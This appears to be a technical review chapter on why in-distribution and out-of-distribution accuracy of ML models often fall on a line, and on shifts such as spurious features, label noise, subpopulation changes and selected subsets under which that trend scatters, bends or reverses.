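ImageNet and ImageNetV2 meet the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A pattern that covers 10% of the old images can then cover between 6.4% and 14.6% of the new ones. For 95% of the 274,560 patterns, narrower limits hold, with δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005.

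### Why ordered models stay near a line

Three ordered models might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data. All three are then right on 60% of the examples, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If these shares become 50%, 12% and 9% on the new data and the models stay ordered, their new accuracies are 50%, 62% and 71%. The middle model now leads the weakest by 12 points and the best leads the middle one by 9, so the trend bends slightly. A straight line through the outer two gives 60.5% for the middle model, which is 1.5 points too low. A larger bend would require the two 10% shares to change by very different factors, and closeness limits how much those factors can differ.

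Proposition 1 makes the argument general. Let a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ be the old accuracies of three ordered models, and let r be the vertical distance of the middle model from the line through the other two. Then

r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 · H + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + g/(a₃ − a₁)) · ν₂,

where H = 2(a₃ − a₂)(a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁) is the harmonic mean of the two gaps in accuracy and g is the larger gap. The δ term limits the bend. It shrinks when the middle model is close in accuracy to either of the others, because H is then small. The ν terms allow for changes in rare patterns and for patterns that did not occur on the old data, such as only the weakest model being right. These can appear on the new data because the models only have to be ordered on the old.

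For accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and the ImageNet values, the limit is 0.345 × 0.1 + 0.008 + 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model halves the largest deviation from the line.

A corollary covers any number of ordered models. Some line passes within

(25/64) · (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

of all of them. The 66 ImageNet models range from 21% to 83%, which gives a limit of about 11 points. The actual models are within 4.4 points of a line fitted to plain percentages, even though they are not perfectly ordered. For three models at 60%, 70% and 80% with dominance probabilities of up to 5%, Mania and Sra searched numerically for the worst case and found a miss of 8.4 points, or 4.5 with the narrower limits. The theory thus explains a roughly linear trend but not one as tight as researchers observe.

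### Two counterexamples

Neither condition is enough alone. Ordered models can be far from a line if the shift is large. Suppose that on new data the same three models are all right on 50% of examples, only the two better ones are right on another 40%, and the best model gets no example right that both others miss. The models are still ordered, but their accuracies are now 50%, 90% and 90%. The line through the outer two gives 70% for the middle model, which is 20 points too low.

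Closeness fails in a similar way if the models' errors are independent. The table shows three such models, again with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, under a shift that stays within the ImageNet limits.

| Models that are right | Old data | Allowed on new data | Chosen for new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest only | 3.6% | 2.0–5.8% | 5.7% |
| Middle only | 5.6% | 3.4–8.5% | 3.4% |
| Best only | 9.6% | 6.1–14.0% | 14.0% |
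| Weakest and middle | 8.4% | 5.3–12.4% | 5.3% |
| Weakest and best | 14.4% | 9.4–20.7% | 20.0% |
| Middle and best | 22.4% | 15.0–31.7% | 15.0% |
| All three | 33.6% | no limit | 33.6% |
| None | 2.4% | no limit | 3.0% |

Among the six restricted patterns, those in which the middle model is right become rarer and the others become more common. The middle model's accuracy falls to 57.3%, while the weakest model's rises to 64.6% and the best model's to 82.6%. This puts the middle model 16.3 points off the line, compared with at most 5.5 for ordered models under the same limits. Most of this shift is impossible with ordered models because the weakest is never right on an old example that the middle one gets wrong.

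### A line where the conditions guarantee little

The conditions are too weak to explain the trend on CIFAR-10. Mania and Sra need δ₂ = 1.7 and ν₂ = 0.02 to cover every pattern there. With those values, the proposition allows three ordered models with accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95% to deviate from a line by 9 points, but the measured CIFAR-10 accuracies lie extremely close to a line. Mania and Sra reply that only rare patterns need the large δ₂, and that the argument can tolerate some violations.

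The definition is also stricter than necessary. If all six patterns became 1.7 times as common, the models would lie exactly on a line of slope 1.7, but δ₂ would be 0.7, a large shift under the condition.

Mania and Sra also left out one of the 67 available ImageNet models, a Fisher-vector model, because 666 of the 12,870 patterns involving it broke the limits. That model still lies near the line. Closeness can be checked only by running the models on both test sets, so nobody can use the theory to predict a line before running the models on the new test set.

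### The probit scale

Proposition 1 allows a shallow curve as well as a straight line. Suppose that δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.2, that both νs are zero, and that one model's accuracy falls from 40% on the old test set to 30% on the new one, while another's falls from 80% to 70%. An ordered model between them with an old accuracy of 60% must have a new accuracy between 46% and 54%. If its new accuracy is 46%, the same bound puts the new accuracy of a model with an old accuracy of 50% within 2 points of 38%. The models may therefore follow two straight segments more closely than one.

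The ImageNet models' accuracies do curve in this way. A probit line fits them to within 1 point, and that line becomes a gentle curve when converted back to percentages. With the narrower limits, the lowest accuracies that the theory allows nearly trace this curve. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit line may fit well only by luck, because the models lie near the edge of the allowed region, but their theory doesn't explain why the models lie there. The account based on skill and difficulty explains the fit better because it produces a probit line directly, although it assumes more.

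### Models with different errors

A model can leave the line if it gets different examples right than other models do, or if the shift changes its patterns by more than the closeness assumption allows. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP, which does better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicts, makes different errors from other models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, using zero-shot CLIP and BiT, a network first trained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. They examined BiT partway through further training on ImageNet, when it was furthest above the line.

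Both models had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard models, while closeness still held, which supports the guess. By the end of its ImageNet training, BiT had returned to the line and its dominance probabilities were ordinary again. A version of CLIP with further ImageNet training was also close to the line, but its dominance probabilities remained high. A model with unusual errors can therefore leave the line but doesn't have to, as expected from a theorem that gives only sufficient conditions.

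Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet images. BiT classified 237 of these correctly, about 10%, and CLIP about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. They conclude that standard models share a scale of difficulty and that the more robust models have a different one.

### Why models share errors

Mania and Sra assume that models are similar and do not explain why. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models, comparing a ResNet-50 with others that differed from it in increasingly basic ways. They measured how often exactly one of two models was right, which is twice the dominance probability if the models are equally accurate. To limit the effect of differences in accuracy, they mostly used models that scored between 74% and 78% on ImageNet.

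Models that differed only in their random starting values had the most similar errors. Errors were progressively less similar between models that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and training data, in that order. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN, a zero-shot model trained on captioned images, scored 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. The gain over ResNet-50 alone is 6.9% of all images, so ALIGN must have been right on at least 29% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, unless the pair was often right when both models were wrong.

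The results suggest that similar training is a major reason for shared errors and that architecture matters less. They do not cleanly separate the effect of the training data from that of the objective, because the most unusual models differed in both and only two models differed in the objective alone.

The test images also contribute to shared errors. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) argues that images every model gets right (trivial) or every model gets wrong (impossible) mask differences between models. In an invented example, two models are each 76% accurate, 50% of images are trivial and 5% are impossible. Even if the models' errors on the remaining images are independent, their dominance probability is 11%, compared with 18% if their errors were independent on all images. A low dominance probability is therefore only partial evidence that models work alike.

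### Shared errors in recent language models

Studies of language models usually measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer. This is a stricter criterion than the one in Mania and Sra's theory, which counts an error as shared whenever both models are wrong, even if their answers differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced agreement 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer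 that the key marks as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. They extended a measure called error consistency,

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement, and the averages for the 66 ImageNet models give about 0.6. The extended measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 130 language models, it rose with accuracy even when the team compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the increase, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

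Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which makes models look more alike when one option is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely each option is to be chosen. Across 38 recent models and ten benchmarks, shared errors were still more common than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. The correction does not account for questions that are hard for every model, so these values may partly reflect shared difficulty.

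Models' errors can also be highly correlated without the models sharing a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters who both gave the true probability of every event would have perfectly correlated errors when scored against the outcomes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows shared errors more directly. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If errors were independent, a vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right on about 98%. However, stronger models sometimes miss questions that weaker ones get right. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and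 these include most of the questions that the best model got wrong.

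## Shifts under which the trend weakens, bends or reverses

Zero-shot CLIP lies above the line that most other ImageNet models follow. Under some shifts, the accuracies of even ordinary models trained on the same data may form a scattered cloud or a curve instead of a line. They may also slope downwards, so that the models with the highest ID accuracy do worst on the new data.

### Scatter at a new hospital

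Camelyon17-WILDS tests whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Given a patch of tissue measuring 96 by 96 pixels, the model must decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The training patches come from 30 microscope slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test patches come from the same 30 slides, while the 85,054 OOD patches come from ten slides from a fourth hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the colours vary between hospitals.

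Miller and colleagues trained many networks and random-features models on this task. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. Half of the patches contain tumour, so 50% is no better than guessing. The team then tried several changes to the training:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, until convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
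| From scratch, stopped early using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early using other OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs of each model did not improve the linear fit for the models trained from scratch. If random variation between runs had caused all the scatter in OOD accuracy around the line, averaging would have divided the variance of that scatter by ten and raised R² from 0.40 to about 0.87. The scatter must therefore come mostly from consistent differences between the models.

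The random colour changes, which imitate the differences between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy and removed much of the scatter. This suggests that the original models relied on stain colours to different degrees. The ID test could not show this because its slides have the same stains as the training data. Averaging then raised R² from 0.77 to 0.95, close to the 0.97 expected if the remaining scatter were due to chance. However, all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so weaker ones might not follow the trend. Miller's team does not explain why early stopping on ID data helped so much.

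Scatter can also arise when the ID test set is too similar to the training set. An earlier version of the wildlife benchmark randomly split photos from the same cameras between the training and ID test sets. The cameras take photos in bursts, so some test photos showed the same animal in the same place as a training photo. Pretrained models all had high ID scores but very different OOD scores, which made the plot almost vertical. The trend was much clearer with the later version, which splits the photos by date. Camelyon17 may have a similar problem, since its ID test patches come from the training slides.

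The OOD patches also resemble one another, because they come from only ten slides. To test whether this matters, Miller and colleagues trained models to distinguish planes from cats and tested them on 10,000 distorted copies of a small number of photos. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two original photos per class and much better with 100 or more. The team reports R² values of 0.66 and 0.94 for this contrast. Repetition in the training data weakened the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89 even when there were only two original training photos per class.

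### Scatter from pixel noise

Adding Gaussian noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images also weakens the linear trend, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller's team gave the noise the same covariance as the images and kept its strength similar, R² rose to 0.93 for the same models.

Photos vary a lot in their broad areas of light and dark and much less in fine detail. Independent noise is equally strong at both scales, so it most harms models that rely on fine detail. Noise with the same covariance as the images obscures each scale in proportion to how much the images vary at that scale, which the Gaussian theorem requires for a linear trend.

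Covariance is probably not the whole explanation. ImageNet photos also vary more in broad shapes than in fine detail, yet many kinds of synthetic corruption produce a clearer trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues do not explain this difference.

### Curves when group proportions change

A subpopulation shift changes the proportions of different groups in the data, such as indoor and outdoor photos. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied six datasets with such shifts and trained 500 networks on each, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In a typical case, a majority group makes up 90% of the training and ID test data but only half of the OOD data. If a model has accuracy M on the majority group and m on the minority group, then

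ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m,

OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

In three of the datasets, the group helps predict the label. For example, 88% of the cats in one training set are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors, so the background is a spurious feature. On these datasets, the models' majority and minority accuracies lie close to a strongly bent curve. Along part of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy have lower minority accuracy, while elsewhere the two rise together.

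Three hypothetical models show how a spurious feature can bend the trend. The majority group contains animals on their usual background, and the minority group contains animals on other backgrounds.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relies mostly on the background | 85% | 30% | 79.5% | 57.5% |
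| Also recognises the animals | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |

Learning the background raises ID accuracy by almost 30 points but OOD accuracy by only 7.5. Learning to recognise the animals then raises OOD accuracy by 25 points and ID accuracy by much less. On the probit scale, a line through the first and third models gives an OOD accuracy of 70% for the second, 13 points too high. A line through the first two gives 63% for the third, about 20 points too low. The line can therefore overestimate or underestimate OOD accuracy, depending on which models are used to fit it.

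Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the spurious feature using four CIFAR-10 classes. Models had to separate things that fly (planes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses). Every training set had 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, with half of the 10,000 images in each category. The team changed only how strongly being a vehicle or an animal predicted the category. The trend curved more when this correlation was stronger.

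This is good evidence that the spurious feature caused the curve, since the group sizes stayed the same. The results on the six main datasets are consistent with this, because on the probit scale the trend remained curved for the three with a spurious feature and became straight for the other three. The curve also appeared with pretrained networks, networks trained from scratch, and three training methods designed for distribution shifts. ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy well in these cases, but the relationship is curved.

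Their theorem is less convincing. It gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups as

[P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1) · P(Z=0))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|,

where Y is the class and Z is the group. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class that belong to the majority group, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on the two classes. The proof assumes that an image contains no information about its group beyond what its class provides. For cats and dogs, this would mean that nobody could tell from a photo of a cat whether it was indoors. No model could then use the background, so the theorem covers only differences that arise because the groups contain different mixes of classes.

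A simulation by the same team fits the spurious-feature explanation better. They trained logistic regression models on data with noisy genuine features and much less noisy spurious ones, and the curve appeared there too. It bent more when they added spurious features or enlarged the majority group.

Spurious features also bias a method that predicts OOD accuracy without OOD labels. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on ID and OOD data, and its estimate relies on accuracy following the same line as agreement. Models that rely on the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so they can often agree on wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that the method overestimated OOD accuracy on the datasets with a spurious feature, while agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly on the others.

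The choice of test images can also bend the trend, and probably explains the sharp bend on ImageNet-A. This set contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network's accuracy on it is zero. Weaker models that share its errors also do badly, while stronger models have more room to improve. Miller and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines for models below and above ResNet-50's ID accuracy.

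### Reversal when models memorise wrong labels

The trend slopes downwards only if whatever raises in-distribution accuracy also lowers out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when models memorise wrong labels.

Large networks can often fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones. If a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", the features that normally distinguish cats from dogs give the wrong answer, so the network has to fit the label using something else in the photo, such as the pattern of the carpet. Features like this, which are irrelevant to the task, are called nuisance features. Having many of them makes memorisation easier, because almost every photo then has a combination that sets it apart. On new in-distribution photos, the effects of these features mostly cancel out, but they can add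 up if a shift moves many of the features in a harmful direction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to get a score and predict the positive class if the score is above zero. The shift leaves the relevant features unchanged and moves each nuisance feature independently. The bound has three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ and at most M, ignoring signs.
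- **Direction.** On average, the shift moves these features against the signs of their weights. The average movement, counting features with larger weights more, is at least γ.
- **Small margins.** No positive score is higher than τγk, where k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses.

Under these conditions, the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least

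1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)),

where C is the highest positive score and σ measures the random variation in the shift. With everything else fixed, the bound rises as the classifier uses more nuisance features. A corollary relaxes the third condition, so that only some of the examples need to have small margins.

An example shows how ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls. Suppose one relevant feature averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a variance of 0.15. The nuisance features average zero and each have a variance of 0.1. The shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The table compares two classifiers that might result from a small and a large training set with wrong labels.

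| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant feature | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Nuisance features used, each with a weight of 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Average ID score in the positive class | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| ID accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Average OOD score in the positive class | 0.1 | 0 |
| OOD accuracy in the positive class | 71% | 50% |
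| OOD accuracy in both classes together | 85% | 75% |

With five times as many nuisance features, the random variation they add to the scores grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The shift lowers the scores five times as much, because every feature moves them in the same direction. The second classifier is therefore better on ID data and worse on OOD data. Lower scores don't reduce accuracy on the negative class, so if the two classes are equally common, a shift of this kind cannot push OOD accuracy much below 50%.

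The theory does not fully show that memorisation leads to the first condition. For one type of linear model, Sanyal and colleagues prove that wrong labels can make the largest nuisance weight large, but the bound requires even the smallest weight in use to be large enough.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST digits with added colours that partly predicted the label, until each network fitted every training label. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

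The team also trained about 400 networks on satellite images from five classes. For 90% of the training images, the class matched a fixed pairing with a world region, so the region was a spurious feature. The OOD images came from later years and did not follow the pairing. The results depended on the labels and on how far training went:

- With wrong labels and complete memorisation, the trend sloped downwards.
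- With correct labels and complete memorisation, it sloped upwards.
- With wrong labels but incomplete memorisation, it sloped upwards less clearly. Early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks had prevented these models from fitting every label.
- With wrong labels but no link between region and class, there was almost no correlation.

On these images, the reversal therefore required wrong labels, memorisation and a spurious feature together. The team had also corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5, far above the estimated error rates for ImageNet's validation set as a whole. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how common reversals are.

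### Why more data may not help

In earlier experiments, more training data of the same kind moved models up the trend line. But in a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell as the training set grew. With correct labels, both rose.

A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. At a 20% error rate, 300 examples include 60 wrong labels and 3,000 include 600. In the simulation, classifiers trained on more data used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. Stronger regularisation raised ID and OOD accuracy, but at every strength the larger datasets with wrong labels still led to lower OOD accuracy.

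The simulation probably overstates how easily the trend reverses. It used a separate shift for each classifier, moving every nuisance feature against its learned weight, whereas real OOD data are the same for every model. When the angle between the shift and this worst direction was varied, the trend sloped downwards below 45 degrees and gradually became positive as the angle approached 90. A random direction among 299 features would typically be within about 3 degrees of 90, where the trend is positive. Reversal therefore needs a shift that systematically goes against what the models have learned. A change in a spurious feature could have this effect, since models trained on the same data tend to learn the feature in the same direction.

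### Checking a new shift with a small sample

| Possible trend | Warning signs | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | The shift changes something that models rely on to different degrees, such as colour or fine detail, or the ID test examples are close copies of training examples | Compare models that have the same ID accuracy but different architectures or data augmentation |
| Curve | The proportions of groups change, and the group predicts the label | Measure accuracy separately for each group, and include models of middling accuracy |
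| Downward slope | Models memorise many wrong labels, and the training data contain a spurious feature | Compare early-stopped models with fully trained ones, and small training sets with large ones |

The choice of models matters as much as the number of test examples, because a narrow selection can hide a curve or a reversal. With a varied selection, a few hundred labelled OOD examples are often enough to reveal a serious failure. With 100 independent examples, each accuracy has a 95% margin of at most about 10 points, which is small enough to tell the best Camelyon17 models from the worst easily. With 400 examples, the fall from 85% to 75% in the example with wrong labels would be about 3.6 standard errors. Checking that a model is within one point of a line takes closer to 10,000 examples.

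These figures assume independent examples. If there are n examples, m from each source, and the model's errors within a source have correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examples. With a correlation of 0.1, 400 patches are equivalent to about 82 independent patches if they come from ten slides, and about 308 if they come from a hundred. At the same correlation, all 85,054 OOD patches in Camelyon17 would be equivalent to only about 100. They also come from a single hospital, so the pattern might be different at another hospital.

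## Whether the line comes from the data or from the models and examples sampled

Different studies have plotted ID against OOD accuracy on the Camelyon17 tumour images and found a scattered cloud, a falling curve and a nearly perfect line. They used different models and different selections of the images. Any such plot covers only the models and examples that researchers chose, so a line may reflect those choices as well as the distribution shift.

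### Models that most comparisons leave out

Miller and colleagues compared many kinds of model on Camelyon17 and found a scattered cloud of points. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead looked at how accuracy changes within one network as training continues. They took ten DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, that differed only in random seed. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one, two, and so on up to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. As the number of epochs changed, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions in nearly all the networks. The changes were small, and close-up plots of these models cover only about two percentage points on each axis.

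To cover a wider range, the team also trained final layers in groups of 24 and penalised the layers in a group for relying on the same features. For each training image, the penalty adds up

∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

over all pairs of layers. Here h is the list of features that the frozen network computes from the image, and gᵢ(h) is layer i's score for its top class. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features most affect that score, so the product is large when two layers depend on the same features in the same way. This produced 24,000 more models, some with lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones. Among them, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

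Comparisons across networks can hide this decline. The ten DenseNets had similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. When Teney's team plotted all ten networks together, using only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical strip with no visible trade-off. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a large study of many architectures, which found no inverse trend on any dataset.

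Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest ID validation accuracy, so their plots omit versions that gained OOD accuracy but lost ID accuracy.

Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets without the diversity penalty. They used ordinary training and well-known alternatives such as balancing the classes, and recorded accuracy after every epoch.

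| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | Assign one of 172 subject categories to abstracts from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two types of bird apart when the usual backgrounds are swapped | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off in fully retrained networks, hardly any when only the last layer is retrained |
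| Yearbook | Classify portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a slight trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission in another period | Mostly positive |

Counting four of the five datasets as inverse is generous, since the trend on Yearbook is mostly positive. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset whose makers deliberately reversed the backgrounds. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is accuracy on the worst group, so the plots compare average accuracy with the lowest group accuracy. The abstracts are the best evidence because the shift is natural and both scores are plain accuracy. Some of the methods in that experiment lower ID accuracy by design, but the trade-off also appeared between seeds and epochs of a single method.

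A theorem in the paper shows how a trade-off can arise in linear regression. Some features predict the target y equally well on both distributions. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the distributions. Suppose a model without spurious features has an error of 1 on both. Adding a spurious feature whose noise has a variance of 0.25 on ID data lowers the ID error to 0.2, because the best model moves its prediction 80% of the way towards the new feature. If the noise variance on OOD data is v, the OOD error becomes

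0.2² + 0.8² · v = 0.04 + 0.64v.

With v = 4, the OOD error is 2.6, much worse than without the feature. But the feature still helps when v is below 1.5. A spurious feature can therefore become several times noisier and remain useful, which may be one reason inverse trends are uncommon.

One objection is that developers rarely train such models. Miller and colleagues' conjecture about the line covers only standard training on ID data, and the widest trade-offs on Camelyon17 come from a penalty that developers would not add if they wanted the most accurate model. But Teney and colleagues also found the decline in ordinary models, though over a narrow range. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common inverse trends are. They also report that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat all their models on both ID and OOD accuracy. The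 trade-off therefore holds within a particular set of models and is not a limit set by the data.

These findings cast little doubt on the ImageNetV2 line. Teney and colleagues use ImageNetV2 as their example of a mild shift, where better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy. Their results matter more for larger shifts and for choosing between versions of a model that differ by a point or two in accuracy.

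### Training data from elsewhere

Training on other data can move a whole group of models to a separate line, as it did with the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2, but it doesn't always. Miller and colleagues found that on satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On wildlife-camera photos, the pretrained models followed a different line. This may be because ImageNet contains many animals and few views from above. The wildlife comparison is less certain, because the models trained from scratch fit their own line poorly.

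CLIP is well above the ImageNet line when used zero-shot. It was trained on far more images than ordinary ImageNet models, with captions instead of class labels, and with a contrastive loss that rewards matching each image to its own caption rather than to others. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these three differences and ruled them out as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Robustness changed substantially when they swapped ImageNet photos, captioned or not, for photos from YFCC, a large Flickr collection. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on the training distribution and that everything else has little or no effect.

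Increasing model size doesn't seem to move models above the line either. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which image changes such as weather grow gradually stronger, found that larger networks had higher OOD accuracy but also higher ID accuracy. It then calculated the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, which removes the effect of ID accuracy. For one family of networks, DeiT3, this was −0.36, so at the same ID accuracy, the larger DeiT3 networks were, if anything, slightly worse on OOD data.

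If training data determine a model's position, a point above the line may only mean that the test images are closer to that model's training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that training sets collected from the whole web cover many domains and may include the ones used for testing. ImageNet also isn't in-distribution data for zero-shot CLIP. The line was fitted to models whose training data resembled only one of the two test sets, whereas CLIP's training data resemble either both or neither.

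### Selecting examples that break the trend

Whether the linear trend appears depends on the choice of test examples as much as on the choice of models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a standard OOD test set for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

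They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models classified each OOD example correctly. They then fixed a subset size S and looked for the S examples that gave the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset, both on the probit scale. Trying every subset is impossible, so each example j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

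correlation + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The table gives the largest subsets on which the correlation was below −0.3, the paper's threshold for an inverse trend. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
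|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photos | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

On PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, the largest inverse subset had only 250 of 3,929 examples. Salaudeen's team reports that rank correlations leave its conclusions unchanged, but they do change the result for hospital 5, where a few extreme models probably produced the negative value. The largest hospital 5 subset on which both measures are below −0.3 has 15,000 images.

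A search through thousands of examples can easily break the trend by chance, simply by collecting examples that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the published correlations. Lucky answers by the first group would not recur in the last. Many of the models are closely related, however, so the team also ran a stricter test in which the first and last groups came from different architecture families. On the chest X-rays, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

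Results on held-out models are good evidence that the subsets are real. The subsets also contradict the idea of a single scale of difficulty. *Deconstructing Distributions* had already identified one such subset, CIFAR-10-Neg, for CIFAR-10 models.

However, a subset with most of the X-rays may contain many images on which ID accuracy makes no difference. Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the best, and that every model is right on another 9,000. On all 10,000, accuracy falls only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation is practically unchanged because it does not depend on how steep the line is. The slope would therefore be a better guide to how much harm is hidden.

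Mislabelled images, like spurious features, can make better models score lower. In a two-class task, a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong. A model that correctly classifies 70% of such images therefore scores 30% on them, while one that correctly classifies 90% scores 10%.

Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule out label errors and general difficulty by testing the examples that the most models got wrong, but this control is weak. They report correlations near zero for these examples. For small subsets of the X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, as expected if no model got any of them right. On hospital 5, the correlation for the hardest examples reaches −0.51, well past their own threshold.

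The team's tests of zero-shot vision-language models, which work from images and text, give clearer evidence against label errors. These models' accuracy on the selected examples was positively correlated with their ID accuracy, with correlations ranging from 0.62 on VLCS, a set of everyday objects, to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Wrong labels would have penalised the better zero-shot models too, so the inverse trend seems to come from something the other models learned from the ID training data. The team doesn't take this as proof that zero-shot models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

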